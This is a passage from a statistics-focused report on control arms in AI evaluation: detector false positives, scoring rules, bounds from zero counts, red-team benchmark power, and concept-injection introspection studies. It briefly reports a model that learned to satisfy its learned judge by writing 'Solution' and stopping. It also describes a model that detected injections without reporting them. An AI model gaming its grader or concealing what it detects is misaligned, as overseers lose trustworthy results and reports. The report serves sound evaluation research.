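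The old control pages may include some AI-generated text, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced some web text before 2022. The study counts any flag on such text as an error. To check how much this mattered, Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the control pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that their main detector had flagged. If Pangram 4 can recognize text from those early models, nearly all of the main detector's flags were probably mistakes.

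### Matching the clean cases to the real ones

A null arm measures the false-positive rate only for cases like those it contains. The 1% rate was correct for the benchmark text but far too low for web pages. The study of admissions essays is more convincing because its clean cases came from applicants to the same program, who wrote essays of the same length on largely the same questions. Its near-zero rate is still weak evidence about false positives on news articles.

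An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. Visokay and colleagues' main detector made mistakes about six times as often on bilingual pages as on English-only ones, so its overall rate would change with the mix of pages even if the detector stayed the same. In the peer-review audit, 30% of the leading systems' mathematical flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An evaluator should draw clean cases from the same source as the real ones and report the false-positive rate for each major group separately.

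Old material becomes a worse match for current writing as time passes. Between the first and last crawls, pages of at least 300 words rose from 49.1% to 54.3% of the sampled population. Visokay and colleagues can adjust for this change because they know each page's length. They can't directly check whether the detector makes more mistakes on recent human writing, because they have no recent pages known to be human-written. Their statistical model allows the error rates to shift once after the control period, but its assumptions largely determine how big that shift can be. People who read chatbot prose every day may also have started to write a little like a chatbot, and essays from 2021 can't be used to test whether a detector mistakes these people's writing for a chatbot's.

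A small set of recent texts written under supervision could show whether the false-positive rate had changed a great deal, though it would be too small to replace the old material.

### Questions whose context lacks the answer

A model that answers questions from supplied passages should also recognize when a passage doesn't contain the answer. To test this, an evaluator needs passages that are on topic but don't answer the question.

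*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) includes about 2,400 such cases, built from ten existing question-answering datasets. A language model rewrote each passage to remove the evidence for the answer while keeping the related material. For example, one question is whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or used transit in 2009, and the altered passage gives those figures only for 2015. Models were told to use only the passage and to answer "unknown" if it didn't contain the information.

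Removing an answer can take more than deleting a sentence, because the same fact may appear elsewhere or follow from other facts. The researchers therefore had a separate model check each rewritten passage for remaining answers, and then had human annotators vote. The annotators agreed more than 98% of the time.

All 18 models scored lower on the altered passages than on the originals, by 13.6 to 68.4 points. Phi-3-medium had the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4%. Asking models to explain their reasoning helped, but the best score was only 71.8%. The models date from September 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

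The original passages are as important as the altered ones, because a program that answered "unknown" to everything would score 100% on the altered passages and close to zero on the originals. The instructions also have to be the same for both sets, because permission to decline can itself lower accuracy. In a related task, Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if the passages disagreed. Accuracy on normal passages, which contained no conflict, fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

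Two newer tests are of the same kind. Ahmed and colleagues give models blank and wrong images, and *RPCBench* gives them flawed recommendation requests. Both tests also include answerable items, which show whether a model declines too often.

A passage without the answer doesn't necessarily make a question unanswerable, because the model may already know the answer. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HYPER*, studied retrieval for medical examination questions. For one benchmark, MedQA, a language model judged that 70% of the sets of passages found by a simple search were not useful for reaching the right answer. Four models given those passages still averaged 69.1%. Even if they got every question with useful passages right, they must also have answered at least 56% of the others correctly:

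(69.1 − 30) / 70 = 0.56

Some of those were presumably lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice. But the models averaged 71.0% with no passages, so they must have known much of the material already.

FaithEval would mark a correct answer from memory as a failure. That makes sense for a system that has to report what is in a patient's file, where a plausible answer from elsewhere could be dangerous, but less sense for a general assistant, whose user may just want the right answer. An evaluator who wants questions that can't be answered without the passage should first ask the model those questions without it, or write questions about invented facts.

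### Scoring when there is nothing to find

Adding clean cases to a benchmark creates an awkward problem with scoring. Evaluators often grade detectors on precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of errors that the detector finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of errors found, FP the number of false flags and FN the number of errors missed. On a document with no errors, recall is zero divided by zero, whatever the detector does. If the detector flags nothing, precision and F1 are also zero divided by zero.

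| Document | Detector's output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | Silent | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| No errors | One false flag | 0 | 0/0 | 0 |
| One error | Silent | 0/0 | 0 | 0 |
| One error | Flags the error only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row shows the correct response to a clean document, but the formula doesn't define a score for it. The evaluator has to choose that score, and the choice can determine which detector ranks first.

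Suppose a benchmark has 100 documents, of which 80 are clean and 20 contain one error each. One detector never fires. Another finds the error in 15 of the 20 faulty documents without any other flags there, but raises one false flag on 24 of the 80 clean ones. These are their average F1 scores under different rules, next to those of a perfect detector:

| Rule | Never fires | Finds 15 of 20 | Perfect |
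|---|---|---|---|
| A correct silence scores 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| A correct silence scores 0 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Leave out documents where F1 is 0/0 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Leave out every clean document | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Add up the counts, then calculate F1 once | 0.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Suppose a test has 80 clean cases and 20 that each contain an error, and a detector earns 1 point for each error it finds. If it also earns 1 point for each clean case it leaves unflagged, a detector that never flags anything averages 0.80 per case and beats one that finds three quarters of the errors but flags more than 15 clean cases. If leaving a clean case unflagged earns 0, even a perfect detector can't average above 0.20.

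Leaving out the undefined scores removes the clean documents that the detector handled correctly and keeps the ones where it raised a false flag, so each detector's average covers a different set of documents. Leaving out every clean document keeps the set the same for all detectors, but then false flags on clean documents don't lower the score. A detector that flagged all 80 clean documents and still found 15 errors would also score 0.75.

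Scoring a correct silence as 1 is the most natural of these rules, and it is easy to work out when it favors silence. Let s be the share of clean documents, h the share of faulty documents in which the detector finds the error, and f the share of clean documents it flags. If each faulty document has one error and gets no false flags, the average score is

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)h

A detector that never fires scores s. Another detector beats it only if

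h / f > s / (1 − s)

A detector is more accurate than one that never flags anything only if the likelihood ratio of its flags exceeds the odds that a document is clean. When 80% of documents are clean, the ratio has to exceed 4. A detector that flags 75% of the documents that aren't clean and 30% of those that are has a ratio of 2.5, so it falls short. If half of the documents were clean, any ratio above 1 would be enough, and the same detector would have an accuracy of 0.725, compared with 0.50 for never flagging. Adding clean documents to make a benchmark more realistic therefore raises the accuracy of a detector that never flags anything.

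This rule counts a false flag on a clean document as much as a missed error. That might suit a spell-checker, but it would be a strange choice for a tool that looks for dangerous drug interactions, where a missed case could kill someone and a false flag might take up two minutes of a pharmacist's time.

The simplest solution is to report the two rates separately. Here, the detector finds the error in 75% of faulty documents and flags 30% of clean ones. A leaderboard that needs a single number can use balanced accuracy, which is 0.725 for this detector and 0.50 for one that never flags anything, regardless of how many clean documents the benchmark contains. Adding up the counts across documents before computing F1 avoids most of the undefined scores, but F1 still falls as clean documents are added, because they add false flags but no errors to find. Evaluators should state the scoring rule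 they use and run a detector that never flags anything through the same scoring code.

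## How much a low or zero count shows

A detector that flags none of 20 clean documents has an observed false-positive rate of 0%, but its true rate could be much higher. If the true rate is p and the documents are independent trials, the chance of no false flags in n documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector with a true rate of 5% therefore has a 36% chance of flagging none of the 20.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a count of zero, statisticians usually set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

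(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so when n is large the exact bound is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. Smith, Winkler and Fryback wrote in *The First Positive* (2000) that the rule agrees with the exact bound to the nearest percentage point once n is above 30.

| Clean cases, with no false flags | Upper 95% bound on the false-positive rate | 3/n |
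|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. It applies equally to AI graders. Kumar and colleagues tested a matcher that made no false matches in 298 pairs. If the pairs were independent, its false-positive rate on such pairs is probably below about 1%.

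A low count above zero is just as imprecise. The error-finding tool at the start of this report flagged one of 20 clean documents, so the upper bound on its false-positive rate is 21.6%. At that rate, its likelihood ratio would be about 4 instead of 18, even if its sensitivity is 90%.

### Repeated runs on the same documents

Suppose an evaluator runs a detector five times on each of 20 clean documents and gets no false flags in 100 runs. The 3.0% bound applies only if runs on the same document are independent. But a detector that wrongly flags a document once will probably flag it again. If the five runs on each document always agree, the evaluator has only 20 independent trials, and the bound is 13.9%.

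Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction for cases between these extremes. With m runs per document and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same document,

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 100 runs count as about 33 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 8.6%. Adding runs on the same documents soon stops helping, because the effective n can never exceed the number of documents divided by ρ, which is 40 here. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the same point about collections of successful results from one model. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.1, a thousand results count as about ten independent ones.

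Kaur calls putting the effective n into the formula for the bound a rough approximation, and recommends reporting the ordinary exact bound alongside one from a statistical model of the clustering. When the count is zero, the results are all the same and contain no information about ρ. The evaluator then has to estimate ρ from similar cases where the detector did make mistakes, or conservatively count each document once.

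Published results don't always allow this correction. Kaur examines the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases on 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

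Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, were more careful with their own count when they tested a fault detector on about 3.5 million episodes of a simulated decision-making system. They treated the system's physical components as the independent units, and only 20 of these had enough data to test. None of the 20 produced a stable false detection in the null arm, so the upper bound on the false-detection rate was 13.9%, below the 20% limit they had set in advance. Most components appeared under more than one level of demand. Counting the 54 combinations of component and demand level separately would have lowered the bound to 5.4%, but they reported that figure only as a description.

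When a human tester adapts each prompt to the model's last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

### Zero in both arms

Two detectors that each flag none of 20 clean documents may still have very different false-positive rates. If one had a rate of 1% and the other 10%, there would be about a one in ten chance that neither flagged any of the 20. The Newcombe–Wilson interval, a common method, gives a 95% range of −16 to +16 percentage points for the difference between the two rates.

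The same caution applies when one count is slightly higher. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, recorded safety failures in 6 of 72 cases with an added policy and 1 of 72 without it. The difference of 6.9 percentage points (interval −0.6 to 15.7) is not statistically significant. The paper rightly doesn't claim that the policy made the models less safe or that it had no effect. The interval includes an increase of 15 points, which would be serious.

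To claim that two arms are equivalent, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. This is the equivalence margin, and the whole interval has to lie inside it. Zhu and Chang compared two ways of planting faults and had set the margin at 0.5 to 2.0 for the odds ratio of detection, where 1 means no difference. Their interval ran from 0.42 to 1.04. The difference was not significant because the interval includes 1, but they did not claim equivalence because it extends below 0.5.

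*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies a similar rule to a single error rate. It classes a promised limit of 5% as kept if the whole interval is at or below 5%, broken if the whole interval is above 5%, and undetermined otherwise. Here is how that rule would classify some null arms:

| False flags | 95% interval | Promise of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 16.8% | Undetermined |
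| 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 24.9% | Undetermined |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% | Kept |
| 15 of 100 | 8.6% to 23.5% | Broken |

The upper ends are higher than in the first table because these intervals allow for error on both sides. The paper reran its undetermined cases with 10,000 simulated draws instead of 2,000. An evaluator whose null arm is undetermined should likewise collect more cases if possible, and otherwise report the result as undetermined.

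A power calculation, done before the experiment, shows whether the arms are large enough to make the comparison worthwhile. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at a one-sided 5% significance level, the number of independent cases needed in each arm is approximately

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Telling a false-positive rate of 10% from one of 5% takes about 340 clean cases per arm. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes 3,679, the figure Kaur gives for detecting a halving in a model's rate of harmful replies.

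Comparing two models is therefore much harder than putting an upper bound on one model's rate of harmful replies. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 adversarial prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to them, the upper bound on its rate for prompts of that kind is 0.57%. But the same 520 prompts have only a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 1% to 0.5%. They are also too few to rule out rarer harms. A model that responds harmfully to one such prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving no harmful replies on AdvBench.

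If both arms score zero, the test may also be inert, which only a positive control can rule out.

### When errors are rare

An apparently low false-positive rate can still mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 1% of documents contain an error. Out of 10,000 documents:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an error | 100 | 90 |
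| Clean | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

When errors are this rare, a zero count from a small null arm is especially weak evidence. With the same sensitivity and prevalence, finding no false flags in 20 clean documents is compatible with anywhere from 6% to 100% of flags being correct. The lower end rises to 48% after 299 clean documents with no false flags, and to 90% after 2,995.

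Smith and colleagues describe a real case in which one author's newborn tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about one child in 250,000. None of the previous 13,000 newborns had tested positive. If the false-positive rate was zero, the baby certainly had the disorder, but if it was 3 in 13,000, the rule-of-three upper bound, the chance that the baby had it was only 1.7%.

To get a usable answer, they combined the results with a prior estimate of the false-positive rate, based on their knowledge of the test and talks with its developers. The prior averaged one in 1,000 and carried about as much weight as one false positive in 1,000 earlier tests. Adding 13,000 tests without a false positive reduced the estimate to one in 14,000, which gave the baby a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. A different prior would have given a different answer, but the assumption was explicit. Follow-up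 tests showed that the baby was healthy.

Using the upper bound as a precaution in such a calculation can backfire, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. In the baby's case, it makes the disorder look less likely, and a doctor who relied on that figure might not treat a sick child. Someone deciding whether to ignore a security alert could dismiss a real threat for the same reason.

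### Correcting an observed rate

A null arm can also correct an estimate of how common something is. Suppose a detector flags 6% of a large collection of web pages as AI-written. Its false-positive rate is 4.5%, as Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages, and its sensitivity is 90%. If θ is the true share of AI-written pages, some flags come from those pages and the rest come from human-written ones:

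observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the corrected share of AI-written pages is (0.06 − 0.045) / (0.90 − 0.045), or about 1.8%. Nearly three quarters of the flags are false. Subtracting the 4.5% false-positive rate from the 6% flag rate would give 1.5%, which is too low because the detector also misses some AI-written pages.

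With these error rates, the uncorrected rate overstates the true share when that share is below about 31%. Above that, missed pages outnumber false flags, so the uncorrected rate is too low.

The corrected estimate is less precise than it looks, because the two error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include all three sources of error in their interval. Before some adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin is

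1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)

where p is the observed rate in n pages, f is the false-positive rate in m₀ clean pages, and s is the sensitivity in m₁ pages known to be AI-written. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary pages and 100 known AI-written ones. If the false-positive rate comes from 1,000 clean pages, the estimate is 1.8% with a margin of about 1.6 points. If it comes from only 200, the margin is 3.3 points, so the data are compatible with no AI-written pages at all. In both cases, most of the uncertainty comes from the null arm, and scanning another million web pages would hardly help.

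The estimate is negative when the detector flags a smaller share of the real pages than of the clean ones. If it had flagged 4% of the web pages, the formula would give about −0.6%. The true share of AI-written pages can't be negative, so either chance affected one of the rates or the clean pages were easier to flag by mistake than the human-written pages in the collection. Lee and colleagues cut off their interval at 0% and 100%. An evaluator should still publish the uncut estimate, because a value far below zero is a sign that the null arm doesn't match the real data. Replacing every negative estimate with zero would also bias an average over many collections.

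The formula assumes that the sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. When the two are close, the denominator is near zero and small errors become large ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a case when he used Mistral Large, a language model, to grade answers to biology questions. The gap between its sensitivity and false-positive rate was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. With a gap of 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes about 11 points in the corrected rate.

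These gaps also show why it is risky to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. In Fiedler's tests, doing so could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Researchers are often tempted to reuse error rates because human labels are expensive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers were similar. In a labeled set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 made 3 false matches on the 94 dissimilar pairs, and the researchers used that rate to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The labeled set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so they call it plausible but untested that the same rates apply to those pairs.

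### Putting the null arm through the whole analysis

All these calculations assume that the null arm went through the same procedure as the main result. Often it didn't, because the researcher tried several prompts, settings or metrics for the main result and reported the one that worked best. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that the null arm then has to go through the same search.

In their running example, a single analysis has a 2% chance of looking convincing when the target is absent and a 90% chance when it is present. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.02, or 45. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance of at least one convincing result without the target is

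1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

and the ratio falls to 0.90/0.33, or about 2.7. This keeps the numerator at 90%, although trying 20 times also helps when the target is present. But the numerator can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 3. After 35 analyses, a convincing result is more likely than not even when there is nothing to find.

A null arm that tests only the final, chosen analysis, called a shallow control, would still measure 2%. It would also miss leakage, where information about the right answers gets into the analysis, for example through training data or the choice of metric. If a tenth of the analyses were leaky, and each of those had a 50% chance of looking convincing without the target, the average chance per analysis would rise from 2% to 6.8%. With 20 tries, the chance of at least one convincing result would be about 76%, and the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2.

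The 33% figure assumes that the analyses are independent, but 20 variations of a prompt tested on the same documents are not. If they tend to succeed and fail together, they count as fewer than 20 independent tries, and the true chance is between 2% and 33%. The tries are also hard to count, because a researcher may have considered an analysis and dropped it after a glance at the data. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the number of tries has no unique value, and they present their formula as a guide to where false positives come from. They recommend measuring the chance by repeating the whole search on data without the target, which doesn't depend on the formula.

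They consider the objection that competent researchers already do this with permutation tests, which shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis. They agree, and describe their argument as a generalization of that practice. But a permutation test is also a shallow control if the researcher shuffles the labels only after choosing the best analysis. They also concede that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference. They claim to add an account of how generative AI does damage, by making convincing results easy to produce when the target is absent.

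Kamitani and Shirakawa also answer another objection, that better models will make convincing outputs more likely to be true. They reply that this happens only if training rewards truth as well as plausibility. A model trained with a learned judge that is given only the output learns to satisfy the judge, as Zhao and colleagues' model did in the training run where it learned to write "Solution" and stop. Kamitani and Shirakawa also don't think that detectors of AI-written text would solve the problem, because knowing that an AI wrote something doesn't settle whether it is true.

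The advice to repeat the whole search on data without the target is sound, but following it takes many analyses. Repeating a search of 20 analyses on one such data set produces one best result, which counts as one trial. Repeating it on 20 data sets takes 400 analyses, and even if none of the searches gives a convincing result, the upper bound is still 13.9% and the likelihood ratio could be as low as 6.5. It usually takes fewer analyses to search on one set of data, fix the chosen analysis, and test it once on new data. The number of tries is then one, and each independent clean case in the new data counts as a separate trial.

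## A worked case: do models notice concepts injected into their activations?

Researchers have used several null arms in testing whether a language model can tell that someone has tampered with its internal state. With most of the later arms, they answered an objection that the earlier ones left open.

As a model reads text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In concept injection, a researcher finds the pattern of activations for a concept such as bread and adds it to the model's own activations while the model works. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got such patterns by asking a model to talk about a word, recording one layer's activations just before the reply, and subtracting the average for other words. The injection at that layer is then

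new activations = original activations + strength × concept pattern

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Here, "detecting" an injection means only answering yes and implies nothing about experience.

### Control trials without an injection

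Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models, none newer than 2025, with 50 randomly chosen words. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. If each model had its own 100 trials, the upper bound on its false-positive rate is 3.0%, so Opus 4.1's success rate is at least six times its false-positive rate.

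This comparison is stricter than it looks, because a success requires naming the right concept, while any claim of an injected thought counts as a false positive. But the 20% is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, so it may be partly luck. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this selection in the vision-language model Gemma-3-27B. They chose the layer and strength using 50 concepts, on which the model succeeded 38.0% of the time. With the same settings, it succeeded 33.0% of the time on 100 new concepts.

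Control trials are most useful with models that tend to answer yes regardless. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Gemma-3-27B using text alone. The base model has only learned to continue text, while the instruct model was trained further as an assistant.

| | Yes with an injection | Yes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
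| Instruct model | about 38% | 0% |

On the injection trials alone, the two versions look equally good.

A false-positive rate of zero also applies only to the prompt that produced it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, the model said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies given under injection suggested awareness of the concept. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, the false-positive rate was zero for prompts numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10", but "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report a thought about apples.

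### Whether any disturbance produces a yes

Control trials remove both the injected concept and the disturbance caused by injecting it. Adding a large pattern to a model's activations might make its answers less certain or bias them toward yes. If the model usually answers no, either effect would make it answer yes more often under injection without noticing anything.

To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The injections did not increase the number of yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open-weight models with 20 questions and 750 injected trials per question. Qwen3-235B answered no to 18 of the questions without an injection, and its rate of yes answers under injection was below 3% on 17 of those 18. The remaining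 question asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, and it answered yes 22.7% of the time.

However, questions with obvious answers are a weak control, as results from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) help to show. The researchers injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked the model about it. They measured the probability that the model would answer yes instead of sampling answers. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, that probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

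If we treat these averages as a single case, the injection multiplied the odds of a yes by about 82. The same increase would raise a 0.001% probability of a yes to only 0.08%, which is compatible with the results for Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' obvious questions, which moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. But it would raise a 50% probability to 99%, and their ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, started near 50% and moved by at most 8.0 points. Multiplying the odds of a yes equally on every question therefore can't explain the result.

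Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked four confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, where the right answer is no but the model is unreliable. Injection shifted the answers to these by up to 25.8 points, compared with up to 39.1 for the question about injection, and under several prompts the confusing questions shifted more. Injection may therefore shift any answer the model isn't sure of, which may account for some of the 39.1 points. They accept that these controls can't definitively establish introspection.

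Disrupting a model's answer can also change it from yes to no. Without an injection, Llama 3.1 405B, the other model in Lederman and Mahowald's test, answered yes when asked if ordinary household fires can destroy diamonds. With an injection, it answered yes only 30.1% of the time. This is weak evidence, because Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection.

Results also differ between models. Victor Godet, cited by Macar and colleagues, found that injections pushed Mistral-22B towards answering yes about as much on control questions, such as whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3, as on the question about injection. He later used a task without yes-or-no answers, which avoids this bias, and found that the model could still detect injections at better than chance.

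### Keeping the set-up and changing the question

A plain factual question also lacks the experiment's unusual framing, so Lederman and Mahowald kept the framing, including the statement that half of the trials would involve a change, and asked about something else. In 29% of coherent replies at one layer and strength, Qwen said it had hands it could feel. In 16.3% of them, it said Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, which it never said without an injection. Its detection rate on the real question averaged 53.9% at that layer, so the framing and the disturbance from the injection could together account for perhaps half of its detections.

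That estimate could be too low, because a model that had become more likely to say yes might still deny having hands, which is harder to believe than that a researcher has injected a thought. A fairer control asks about something equally believable. While injecting a concept into Qwen, Lederman and Mahowald showed it a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, yet at many injection layers it said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself.

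At some layers, Qwen answered yes much more often about itself than about another model. Lederman and Mahowald took this gap, in an earlier version of their paper, as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They later lost confidence in that reading because the prompt about the other model contained a transcript and was much longer. When they asked about Qwen itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate at the early layers was also low. With a short prompt about another model, the rate of yes answers rose considerably, although it often stayed below the rate for Qwen itself. Mahadi and colleagues had to correct the same mistake in their test of legal texts.

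### Random patterns as a sham control

A sham injection adds a random pattern of the same size as the concept's. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 never reported random patterns until they were as large as a concept pattern at strength 8, four times the strength used in most of the experiments, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random noise of the same size as the concept's pattern had almost no effect.

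Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran the sham on models that take images, injecting 150 concepts and 150 random patterns while the model looked at a plain gray image. These are four of their six models:

| Model | Yes, no injection | Yes, random pattern | Yes, concept | Detects and names the exact concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 of 972 | 0.0% | 44.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 of 151 | 9.3% | 61.3% | 3.3% |
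| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28 of 151 | 21.3% | 30.0% | 5.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 150 of 151 | 2.0% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

For Gemma and Qwen, the disturbance alone doesn't explain the yes answers. LLaVA's results are much less convincing because random patterns produced most of the same effect. But Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the patterns only in size, and patterns of equal size may not disturb a model equally. A network may react strongly to a pattern it has learned and hardly at all to random numbers.

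Qwen's 9.3% rate of yes answers to random patterns is a false-positive rate if the claim is that it recognizes concepts. If the claim is that it notices tampering, those answers are correct, and the random patterns are a positive control that it mostly failed.

InternVL's 150 false alarms show that the control trials also have to match the images. With nothing injected, it claimed an injection for every picture of an object, but not for the gray image used in the injection trials. A control with only the gray image would have missed the problem. When the researchers reworded the prompt, Gemma also claimed an injected thought on 93% of object pictures. Its "thoughts" were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. The figure of 3 in 972 doesn't include these trials.

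### A specific concept or only a disturbance

Qwen3-VL-8B usually said it detected an injection but almost never named the concept. Naming the concept doesn't prove detection either, because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whatever the question. To measure this effect, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made the same injections and asked for the first word that came to mind. Qwen named the concept 8.7% of the time, more often than when they asked about injected thoughts.

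Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect only that something unusual has happened, and then guess what it was. Of Qwen3-235B's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". When they stopped the injection before the reply began, the model still claimed detection about as often, but it mentioned the right word much less often if the injection had been at later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

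As part of their case, they say the wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept. However, they told their grader to accept any word close in meaning to the concept, so few related guesses could be marked wrong. The large share of "apple" guesses is better evidence, since it shows that the model had a default answer.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found opposing evidence. After the injection had stopped, they asked the model to pick the concept from a list of nine and read its choice from a late layer. The choice carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). The model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the concept, but never picked "cats" or "bread" correctly. Random noise could not produce this result, although the 1.66 bits came from the best of 24 prompts.

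Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects without the model recognizing it as an injection. One of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' own results fits this reply. With no explanatory document in the prompt, the model's choice of item still carried 0.61 bits of information about the injected concept, but the probability that it answered yes when asked about an injection rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

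The best evidence that a model can identify what it detects comes from Gemma-3-27B. It named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, and in 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. Its answers never matched when scored against unrelated concepts, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. The 3.3% may understate the effect of ordinary steering if the model tends to give the same first word regardless of the injection. None of the other four models that followed the first-word prompt named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for a first word.

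Macar and colleagues found that detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on largely different parts of Gemma. This suggests that a model can detect an injected concept with little ability to name it.

### Concepts that the model never detected

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma-3-27B, 100 times each. The model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. If the trials were independent, the true detection rate for each of those 63 is probably below 3%, but that estimate applies only to the layer and injection strength used.

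A zero could mean that the pattern did nothing. After an injection of "silk", the model denied detecting anything, and its reply showed no trace of the concept. A zero could also mean that the pattern affected the model but the model didn't report it. After an injection of "mirrors", the model again denied detecting anything, but then wrote about self-perception.

The model could also have an internal signal that doesn't reach its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability of a yes at different layers of their 64-layer model. When a concept was injected, that probability approached 100% around layer 60, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the activation pattern linked to refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8%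 to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. This means that in at least some trials, the model had detected the injection but didn't report it.

The scoring could also produce a zero, because the grader counted incoherent replies as failures to detect the injected concept. An injection strong enough to garble every reply would get the same score as one that had no effect.

A positive control can narrow this down. Macar and colleagues began some of the model's replies with a claim to have detected a thought, then let the model name the thought. If it names the injected concept, such as "silk", the injection affected the answer, but this doesn't show that the model noticed the injection.

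### What each arm rules out

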